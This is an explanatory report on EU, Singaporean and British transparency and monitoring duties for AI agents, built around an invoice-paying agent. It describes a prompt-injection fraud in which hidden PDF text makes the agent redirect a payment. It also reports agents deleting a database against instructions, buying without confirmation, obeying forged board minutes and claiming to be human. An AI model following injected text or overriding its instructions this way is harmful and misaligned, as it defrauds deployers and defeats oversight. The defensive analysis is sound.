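# Transparency and monitoring duties for AI agents

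## What an AI agent is and who answers for it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. A chatbot asked about an overdue invoice produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent asked the same question may look up the invoice, write to the supplier and send the money. Businesses already use agents in customer service, recruitment, clinical decision support and critical infrastructure, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a survey of the relevant European rules.

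Transparency duties require the businesses behind an AI system to tell others what it can do, where it fails, or sometimes just that it is a machine. Monitoring duties require them to watch the system at work and keep records of what it did. The European Union's AI Act contains many duties of both kinds, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that lawmakers drafted it before agents came into wide use. The Act does not define the term "AI agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover agents. It is harder to determine which of the Act's classes an agent belongs to.

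### The parts of an agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, publishes the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents. The framework breaks an agent down into eight components. They are easiest to follow through an example, such as an invented furniture maker whose agent reads supplier emails, checks prices on the web, updates the company's ledger and pays invoices of up to 5,000 euros.

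The central component is a language model, which reads and produces text. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and limits: match every invoice to an order, query any price well above the market, pay only suppliers on the approved list. Memory stores what the agent may need again, for instance that a certain timber merchant always bills in two parts. Planning is the model's trained ability to turn a goal into a series of steps. Tools are the programs the agent uses to reach anything outside itself, here the mailbox, a web search, the ledger and a connection to the bank. Protocols are shared formats for requests between agents and tools, or between one agent and another. The last two components are for safety. Controls restrict what the agent may see and do, and logging keeps a time-stamped record of what it did.

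An email arrives from the timber merchant with an invoice for 3,200 euros. The software that runs the agent passes the email to the model, along with the instructions and anything relevant from memory. The model writes a plan to find the order, compare the price, record the invoice and pay. It then writes a request, in a fixed format, to search the ledger. This is a tool call, a single request by an agent to another program. The model only produces text, so it cannot open the ledger itself. Ordinary software around it checks the request against the controls, runs the search and returns the result as text. The result shows an order for forty oak boards at 80 euros each. The model then writes three more requests in turn, for a web search on the price of oak, a new entry in the ledger and a payment of 3,200 euros. The payment tool checks the sum against the limit, sends the money and returns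 a confirmation, all without a person looking at any of the four tool calls.

Each result affects what the agent does next, so nobody can predict its conduct from its instructions alone. If the web search had found oak at 50 euros a board, the same agent with the same instructions might have held the invoice back for a clerk.

Where a limit is set also matters. The furniture maker could write "never pay more than 5,000 euros" into the instructions, and the model would usually comply. Or it could set the limit in the payment tool, which would then reject any larger request, whatever the model wrote. IMDA recommends setting it in the tool, because a model may bypass or "forget" a limit that exists only in its prompt. A limit in the tool is also much easier to prove to an outsider, because an engineer can check the rule directly, whereas the evidence for an instruction is a record of how often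 the model has followed it so far.

Larger systems divide the work among several agents. One agent might read the emails and pass its findings to another that makes the payments, or a supervising agent might call specialised agents as if they were tools. Each agent then needs fewer permissions. But if the agent that reads the invoices makes a mistake, the agent that pays them receives wrong data that looks sound.

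### What an agent can do, and how much it decides

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, two properties that are often confused when an agent is called "autonomous". The action-space is the set of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to pursue its goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely a human is involved.

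An agent's autonomy and its action-space can vary independently. In the framework's example, one software-engineering agent may search and read any file to diagnose a fault but can't change files or reach outside systems, so it has a good deal of autonomy in a small action-space. Another may browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, so it has a large action-space and very little autonomy. A company worried about what its agent could do should take away a tool or a permission. If it is worried about the agent's judgement, it should start with tighter instructions or more human approvals.

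The most useful distinction within the action-space is between reading data and changing it. The invoice agent only reads the mailbox and the web, but it writes to the ledger and moves money through the bank. A bookkeeper can correct a wrong ledger entry with another entry, while money sent to the wrong account may be gone, and IMDA accordingly counts reversibility as a separate risk factor. Reading is safer than changing data, but it can still cause harm. An agent that can only read the ledger cannot corrupt it, but it can still leak a confidential price in a web search. Outside text can also contain prompt injection, which is hidden wording that an agent mistakes for an instruction.

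Some agents have no defined list of tools. A computer-use agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, so its action space is roughly whatever a person could do at that machine. The permissions on the account it uses have to determine whether it can change things or only read them.

On human involvement, IMDA distinguishes four levels, adapted from a scale published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

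| Level | What the human does | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk confirms each search, ledger entry and payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps; can pause the agent or take over at any time | The clerk approves each ledger entry and each payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or deals with failures | The clerk approves only payments above 5,000 euros |
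| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing beforehand; may audit afterwards | The clerk looks through the week's payments on Friday |

The furniture maker's arrangement belongs in the third row because a person must approve anything above 5,000 euros. But nobody approved the 3,200-euro timber invoice, so in practice that invoice belongs in the fourth row. The level of involvement can differ between actions by the same agent, so it describes a type of action better than it describes a whole agent.

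IMDA includes a case study of Dayos, a business-automation company based in Singapore, that takes this approach. The company scored every type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer signs off the repair. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for any of the three groups, so the case is evidence that a company can sort actions this way but provides little evidence of whether Dayos sorted them correctly.

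### The parties behind an agent

An agent usually involves several businesses. Under EU law, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for private use. Suppose the furniture maker bought its agent from an accounting-software company, which had built it on a language model from a large AI developer.

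| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The AI developer | How it trained and tested the model; little of the ledger or the tools | The model and its built-in safeguards |
| System provider | The accounting-software company | The agent's design and test results; live activity if the contract allows | Tools, standard instructions, what the log records |
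| Deployer | The furniture maker | Its own books and payments; whatever logs the system provider opens to it | Permissions, payment limit, who approves, whether to use the agent at all |
| User | The accounts clerk | Approval requests and finished entries | Single decisions; can pause the agent |
| Person affected | The timber merchant, a sole trader | A payment, or the lack of one | Nothing inside the system; can complain |

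In practice, the chain is often longer, because other firms supply the web search, the bank connection and the platform the agent runs on. It can also be shorter, because a company that builds an agent for its own use is both system provider and deployer.

No single party in the table has a full view of an agent and its risks. Model providers have the technical expertise and the resources, as Gardhouse and colleagues observe, while system providers and deployers know the setting in which the agent works. A model provider cannot fully foresee risks that arise only once somebody connects its model to particular tools in a particular business. Some safeguards belong with the model provider. Training a model not to reproduce sensitive data, for example, is more reliable than asking every company downstream to build its own filter. But system providers and deployers have to keep managing risk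 after deployment, even though they did not make the model.

Those companies may not know what information a bought-in agent draws on or how it stores data. IMDA advises deployers to demand disclosures about capabilities and data handling, and to ask for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. If a supplier cannot offer these, IMDA advises deployers to choose another supplier or give the agent less to do. That is sensible for a bank with a procurement department, but a furniture maker choosing between two accounting packages has much less leverage.

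A company can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose to a high-risk use. Under Article 25(2) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, the furniture maker would become its agent's provider if it set the agent to ranking job applicants. The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the original provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system to a high-risk use. Such a clause in the terms of sale could therefore leave the furniture maker with a provider's duties but without the information to fulfil them.

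When an agent makes a mistake, such as paying the wrong person, official guidance mostly holds the deployer accountable. In IMDA's view, the organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes a similar position for the financial firms it supervises. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether they built the system or bought it.

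There is a good case for giving the deployer most of the responsibility, since it chose the task, set the payment limit and saves on wages, and an injured supplier needs one obvious party to claim against. But the deployer then also answers for the model's behaviour, which it can neither inspect nor alter. Gardhouse and colleagues point to American experience with ordinary software, where vendors have sometimes pushed risk management onto their customers, and argue that responsibility works badly when it is separated from practical control. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in legal liability, especially for model developers. Governments have not settled the question. In November 2026 a Singaporean minister told Parliament that the country was still developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry and foreign partners, according to AsiaOne's *Who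 answers for AI agents?* (2026). The deployer can reasonably carry most of the responsibility only if the companies above it in the chain are required to tell it what they know.

### Who needs to know, and what kind of rule applies

Three audiences need different information about an agent. Regulators need evidence that a company did what the law required, with enough technical detail to check it. Businesses further down the supply chain need to know what the model or system does badly, so that they can set limits before anything goes wrong. Their staff need a practical version of this information. IMDA recommends telling users, at a minimum, what actions the agent can take, what data it can reach and what remains their own responsibility. People affected by the agent need much less detail. The timber merchant wants to know whether a machine handled the invoice and whom to call about it.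 One document cannot serve all three audiences, because a full account of the agent's permissions and limits would help a fraudster as much as a regulator.

These rules also vary in force. The AI Act is binding, but it takes effect in stages. Its first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have covered systems intended to interact with people, so letting the furniture maker's agent answer suppliers' emails would be enough to trigger a transparency duty. The heavier requirements for high-risk systems have been adopted but do not yet apply. They start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Other binding laws apply alongside the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) and rules on cybersecurity and product liability. An agent that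 handles a sole trader's name and bank details comes under the GDPR however the AI Act classifies it.

Voluntary guidance can carry legal weight. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is optional, but a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it meets the corresponding duties in the Act. Singapore's framework offers no such benefit. *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, by Bird & Bird, explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. A deployer can still make the framework's recommendations on logs and disclosure binding on a supplier by including them in a contract.

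## Why agents attract extra duties

The case for special duties rests on five claims about agents: some of their actions are irreversible, outside text can redirect them, their errors build up over many steps, they work faster than people can check, and the knowledge needed to control them is spread over several firms. Agents combine all five problems, and nobody scripts their steps in advance, but each problem also occurs elsewhere. For example, ordinary payment software sends money that nobody can recall, and carmakers depend on parts they did not design. Each claim supports a different duty, so a weak claim undermines only the duty that depends on it.

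### Irreversible actions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known failures. Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

A more ordinary failure may matter more to a bookkeeper. If the bank connection drops just after the invoice agent requests a payment, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and it may pay twice if it simply tries again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark in which a simple retry after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the bank recognise a repeat. In another benchmark, LIMBO,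 such keys cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. A key computed from the request's wording may not match on the second attempt, because the agent's model writes the request afresh each time, but a key based on the invoice number would.

The claim about irreversibility therefore holds for only a few tools, mainly those that pay, send or delete. It supports requiring human approval before such steps, as IMDA also recommends, and requiring a record of which actions have already taken effect, but it doesn't justify making a clerk approve every ledger entry.

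### Hostile instructions in outside data

The invoice agent has to read what strangers send it. A fraudster can exploit this by sending an email that looks like the timber merchant's, with a PDF invoice for 4,800 euros copied from a genuine order. The PDF also contains a few lines of white text on a white background. No clerk would notice them, but the software that extracts the text passes them to the model with everything else. In these lines, the fraudster claims that the merchant has changed banks, gives a new account number and tells the reader to update the supplier's record before paying.

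The model receives the company's instructions and the contents of the PDF as one stretch of text. Training makes it more likely to put the company's instructions first, but nothing in the text enforces that order. If the model follows the hidden lines, it writes one tool call to change the account number and another to pay 4,800 euros. The supplier is approved and the sum is below the limit, so the payment tool sends the money. Wang and colleagues describe prompt injection as crossing the boundary between data, which informs a decision, and authority, which permits an action.

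Fraudsters already try false bank details on human clerks, but an instruction hidden in an email to an AI agent is harder to spot afterwards. One that works on a popular accounting product may also work on every company that uses it. Hidden instructions can reach the agent by other routes too, such as its tools and memory. A false note in memory saying that a clerk had verified the fraudster's account could keep misleading the agent long after somebody deleted the email.

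How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on what the attacker can reach. InjecAgent, a test of 1,054 cases, found a success rate of 24% against one agent built on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models may well resist better, but the risk is specific enough to justify testing agents with hostile input before release and logging what they read as well as what they do. In a log of tool calls alone, the fraudulent payment would look routine. Tighter permissions would do more than testing or logging, because this fraud fails if the agent cannot change bank details.

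### Errors over many steps

Suppose that closing the month's accounts takes the invoice agent 50 steps, and that it gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that an error in one has no bearing on the others, the chance of getting them all right is the product of the separate chances:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time. At 69 steps, the chance falls below half. To complete 50 steps without error 99% of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

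Real steps are rarely independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the share of tasks an agent completes. If 1% of month-end files arrive in a format the agent cannot read, and it gets every step wrong on those files and every step right on the rest, its accuracy per step is still 99%, but it now completes 99% of the tasks.

Dependence can also make one error lead to others, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the experiment, researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, and accuracy on later steps fell. If 99% is the agent's accuracy before its first mistake, self-conditioning doesn't change the 60% figure, but it leads to more mistakes in the other 40% of runs.

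The calculation also treats every error as final. In a simple model from Wang and colleagues, a run is either clean, contaminated by an error the agent could still correct, or irreversibly failed. If each clean step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible at each later step, an agent that never corrects itself finishes 50 steps clean about 60% of the time and fails irreversibly about 26% of the time. If the agent also has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, those figures become about 90% and 7%. The 5% and 25% rates are illustrative, but outcomes in the model depend heavily on catching errors early.

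Agents are still poor at rescuing their own failed runs. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested them on computer workflows of more than 60 steps, and GPT 5.5 completed 85% of them from a clean start. But when frontier agents took over their own failed runs without a hint, they rescued only 22% to 24%, and none that had failed through a planning error. In the invoice example, rescuing a quarter of the failed runs would raise the success rate from 60% to about 70%.

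The main difficulty seems to be silent errors. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered when they saw an explicit error message, but they overlooked details when nothing prompted them. Agents then reuse the mistake in later steps as if it were correct, a pattern that *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) also describes.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. The study used an AI model to classify the failures. It looked only at failed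 runs, so it doesn't estimate how often agents fail.

These findings support monitoring during operation, since a test before release cannot catch an error that first occurs during use. They also support logging the whole task, because at the typical intervals in the study, an error in a 50-step task would occur around step 9 and become visible only after step 40. Automatic checks against outside facts, such as a nightly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement, would also help because they make silent errors explicit.

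### Speed and divided knowledge

In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, gives the example of an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost simultaneously, which a user may struggle to follow. Speed alone is a weak argument for extra duties, because a deployer can slow an agent down. The furniture maker, for example, could hold every payment until five o'clock without losing anything.

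The volume of actions is harder to deal with. If the agent handles 200 invoices a day with four tool calls each, a clerk who spent thirty seconds checking every call would need almost seven hours a day. That would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent, and a clerk who approves hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them properly. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. This supports using automated monitoring, reserving human attention for a small number of consequential actions, and having a reliable way to stop the agent.

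Knowledge about an agent is divided between the model provider, the software company and the deployer. Other industries have similar divisions, but a carmaker can test the finished car before selling it. A deployer may connect an agent to new tools and data long after buying it, so nobody has tested the finished system unless the deployer does. The problem grows when the agent deals with other firms' agents. If the timber merchant also uses an agent to send invoices and chase payments, neither company can inspect or restrict the other's. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Disclosure along the supply chain solves part of this problem. Incident reporting also helps, because a fault that looks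 like bad luck to one customer may be an obvious pattern across a hundred.

### Project Vend

In a well-known business trial in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in the staff lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, reports that the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, could search the web, use an email tool, keep notes and chat with customers, and controlled the prices. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves.

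Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a while it also claimed to be a person and said it would deliver goods in a blue blazer. Anthropic attributed many of the failures to poor tools and instructions and expected better ones to help.

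In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase with newer models, a customer database and an inventory that showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that made Claudius, the agent running the shop, check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80% but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Neither saw a problem with a contract to fix the future price of onions, which is illegal under American law, until an employee stepped in. Claudius still had no access to a payment interface, so a human checked its purchases.

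Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal journalists test both versions. In Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, the older version faced nearly 70 journalists. One got it to stop charging by inventing a company rule. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The newer version and its chief executive agent held out until a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending all for-profit sales, which both agents accepted.

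The trial is poor evidence of how an agent would perform with ordinary customers, because the testers were trying to break the system and the model had fewer safeguards than Anthropic's commercial products. It is better evidence about fraud, since the forged minutes worked much as the hidden lines in the PDF would, by passing off untrusted text as an order from someone in charge.

### How reliable agents are now

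Agents have improved a great deal since those trials. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending business in which some suppliers try to cheat the model. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of about $15,500 over five runs, about twice as much as GPT-5.5. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' newer agent, Vendo, rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery when Fortune journalists tested it in 2026. The Wall Street Journal's agents had fallen for much the same trick, though one refusal does not show how often Vendo would resist it.

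Faced with dozens of simultaneous requests, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event. A false purchase record may worry an accounts department more than a free PlayStation, since nobody would look for it. Another Andon Labs agent, Luna, manages a real shop in San Francisco. It wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna recommended dismissal only after the company told it to look up its own rules. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The shop had not made a profit by August.

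Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each task five times. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and some did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The newest models broke far fewer rules in simulated customer service, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund, a mistake an invoice agent could also make. The customer-service results come from only 26 airline tasks, and the study left out deliberate attacks, so the fall in violations is weak evidence that newer agents better resist prompt injection.

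The 2026 evidence weakens any argument that agents are too incompetent for routine business. The argument for monitoring them holds up better, because their remaining failures are irregular and often silent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because nobody checks an autonomous system's work before it takes effect.

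### The case against agent-specific duties

Much of the law already applies to agents. If a furniture maker pays a timber merchant's invoice late, the merchant has the same claim whether a clerk or a program made the mistake. The four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) agree that existing British rules on transparency, fairness, safety, consumer protection and competition cover agents. Technology-neutral rules also remain useful as technology changes, whereas a statute about agents might be obsolete by the time it took effect.

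Lawmakers would also have to define "agent", and official papers disagree on what it means. IMDA acknowledges the lack of consensus and concentrates on agents built on generative AI. The DRCF includes other algorithms, even the recommender systems that choose what people see online. Reid and colleagues look for a repeated loop of planning, acting and observing, which they also find in chess engines and self-driving cars. A broad definition would burden software that nobody worries about, but companies might redesign or relabel their products to avoid a narrow one.

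Extra duties also add costs to harmless uses. According to the DRCF, most current agents work under close supervision and handle only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. Full documentation, approval and audit duties for such an agent could cost more than any mistake it is likely to make, and the expense would be hardest on small firms.

The main argument for extra duties is that lawmakers wrote many existing ones assuming that a person stands between an AI system's output and its consequences. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents break this assumption. For example, telling staff about a system's weaknesses is a sensible safeguard if they read its output before acting on it, but it does little when the output is itself a payment. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the AI Act also relies on systems having clear boundaries when they enter use and fairly stable risks afterwards.

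This reply has less force against liability law, which can compensate the merchant even when no human intermediary was involved. But compensation comes after the harm and depends on someone proving what happened. If the agent kept no log, the merchant may be unable to prove a sound claim. The DRCF partly concedes this point. It warns that poor transparency and cascading errors can make responsibility harder to establish in systems with several agents, and it calls for clear thresholds at which an agent must seek human approval. It therefore disagrees with advocates of new rules more about whether legislation is necessary than about what a careful company should do.

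The objections about definition and cost are strongest against duties that apply to anything called an agent, and weaker against duties that depend on what a system can do without approval. Under the second approach, a program that only sorts a mailbox would need little beyond basic privacy and security controls, while one that can send 5,000 euros would need payment records, monitoring and a step that requires a person's approval. Rabanser and colleagues likewise recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. Companies would have to reassess an agent whenever they gave it a new tool or permission, because connecting the mailbox program to the bank would immediately change the duties that apply to it.

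## Which agents the law covers

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties according to what a provider intends a system for. These duties cover a program that ranks job applicants for a manager to read, but not the invoice agent, even though the invoice agent can do more without approval. Other rules depend on contact with people, the computing power behind a model, the developer's revenue or the presence of personal data. None of these criteria depends on whether a system is an agent.

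### Intended purpose

The British law firm Bristows points out that an AI agent fits the AI Act's definition of an AI system more fully than a chatbot does. It is less certain which risk class an agent falls into.

Article 6 provides two routes into the high-risk class. Under one, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to narrow this route. It excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that books appointments for a hospital scanner would be excluded, but one that sets the scanner's radiation dose would not.

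The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the listed uses count, and the Commission must formally amend the annex to add one.

Under both routes, much depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind, judged from its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider classifies its own system before selling it. National authorities can overrule this classification and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

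Purpose is a workable test for a program that reads X-rays, but it is hard to apply to an agent that can do almost any office work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, addresses this problem. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer alone would not be enough. Suppose the accounting-software company forbids recruitment in clause 14 of its terms, but a video on its website shows the agent shortlisting applicants for a warehouse job. Under the draft, the clause would not keep the agent out of the high-risk class. The company would have to state the limit clearly and concretely in all its materials.

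The Commission's reading of the Act is bold. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose in terms of a specific context and conditions of use, so a provider could argue that an all-purpose agent has no high-risk purpose until somebody gives it one. The Commission has the better practical case, because the provider's argument would let companies reduce their duties by describing their products vaguely. But the Commission's reading could also cover a provider whose customers never use the agent for hiring.

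The guidelines were still not final in early December. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Regulators will probably still start from the guidelines, and Secure Privacy advises providers that depart from them to keep a record of their reasons.

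Human approval does not change an agent's class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a recruitment agent remains high-risk even if a manager makes every decision. Splitting the work among several agents does not change the class either. If one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job and a third writes the shortlist, the Commission would assess them as a single system. Bristows notes that agents a company sells separately may still be separate systems. Each could then need its own conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale.

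A provider can exempt a system with an Annex III use if its part in the decision is minor. Article 6(3) allows this on four grounds:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
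- It prepares material for an assessment that comes later.

The Commission interprets all four exemptions narrowly. None applies to a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data to evaluate someone's abilities, behaviour or circumstances. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus simplified registration but kept it mandatory.

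### The invoice agent and the recruitment agent

*AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies an agent that extracts data from invoices, checks them against orders and triggers payment. The agent is not part of a product that needs a safety assessment, so it is high-risk only if it has a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The paper finds no such use unless the agent also assesses creditworthiness. The classification is the same whether the agent can pay 50 euros or 5,000, and whether or not a clerk is involved.

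Small additions to the agent's tasks could change whether its use is high-risk, partly because several Annex III uses concern only natural persons, and the Commission counts sole traders as natural persons. Suppose the furniture maker lets the agent decide which customers may pay in 60 days. Scoring the owner of an unincorporated café from her personal finances is a high-risk use, but scoring the café from its business data alone is not, and neither is checking a limited company's balance sheet.

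The same distinction between a person and a business matters when the agent chooses suppliers. The agent can compare quotes from two self-employed upholsterers without becoming high-risk, because it is assessing proposals. But if it ranks the upholsterers by how reliable they seem, it is selecting people for work, which Annex III covers under employment even though neither upholsterer would become an employee.

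Suppose the furniture maker also advertises for a joiner and gives the same agent a tool for screening applicants. The agent reads sixty emailed applications, scores each one against the job description and sends the owner the best ten. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Under the draft, it is enough that the agent appreciably influences the final choice, even if the owner makes it, and the agent does this by drawing up the shortlist.

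The agent is high-risk because no exemption applies. Scoring candidates is more than a procedural or preparatory task, and it is also profiling, which rules out all four grounds for exemption.

The provider could probably claim an exemption if the tool only converted the sixty CVs to one layout, or sorted degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight. It would lose the exemption if the tool's output went to a second agent that ranked the candidates.

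| Task added to the invoice agent | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare quotes from self-employed upholsterers | No | It assesses proposals |
| Rank the upholsterers by likely reliability | Yes | It selects people for work |
| Score a customer from her personal finances | Yes | It assesses a person's creditworthiness |
| Convert CVs to one layout | Probably exempt | The task is procedural or preparatory |
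| Convert CVs and pass them to an agent that ranks them | Yes | The two agents count as one system |
| Score applicants and draw up a shortlist | Yes | It evaluates candidates |

It is less obvious who would owe the provider's duties, such as preparing the technical documentation, because that can depend on how the software company advertised its product. If the company sold the screening tool as an extra, the company is the provider and the furniture maker is the deployer. If the company sold an agent only for invoices and the furniture maker connected the tool itself, the furniture maker changed the agent's intended purpose and became the provider. But if the company advertised an agent for "your whole back office" with no consistent limits, under the draft its product would have been high-risk and the company would have been the provider from the start.

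It is also unclear whether the invoice work would become high-risk along with the applicant screening. The Commission excludes functions that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Paying for timber does not contribute to hiring a joiner, but the two tasks may not be separable because they would share a model, a memory and a mailbox. A separate recruitment agent with its own permissions would make it easier to argue that the invoice work is not high-risk, and would keep applicants' details away from the ledger.

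### Contact with people, and the model underneath

Article 50 requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine, whatever the agent's risk class. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the article on 2 August 2026, the day it took effect. It applies when an agent interacts directly with people, so the invoice agent is covered only because it writes to suppliers. If it only paid the timber merchant's bill, it would affect the merchant just as much but would not be covered, because it would not interact with anyone.

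Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic content. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, providers whose systems were already on the market on 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

Article 4 requires every provider and deployer to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems. The Omnibus removed the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but the furniture maker still has to do something, such as give the clerk who approves payments an hour's training.

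The language model inside the agent comes under separate rules. A general-purpose model has systemic risk, in the Act's terms, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) or if the Commission designates it. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, by the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from, and then by six. For 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

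6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

That model is just above the threshold. A model with half as many parameters, trained on the same text, would be below it, at 6 × 10^24.

Only the model's provider has the extra duties. The accounting-software company doesn't take them on by connecting the model to a ledger and a bank, because the law treats the model and the agent separately, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains. This leaves a gap, because the invoice agent may run on a model whose developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, yet nobody has high-risk duties for the agent itself, which contains the payment tool.

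The rules for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later. Supervision has begun, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Providers may use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), although commentators sometimes credit the Code with one. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that the EU has published in its Official Journal, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

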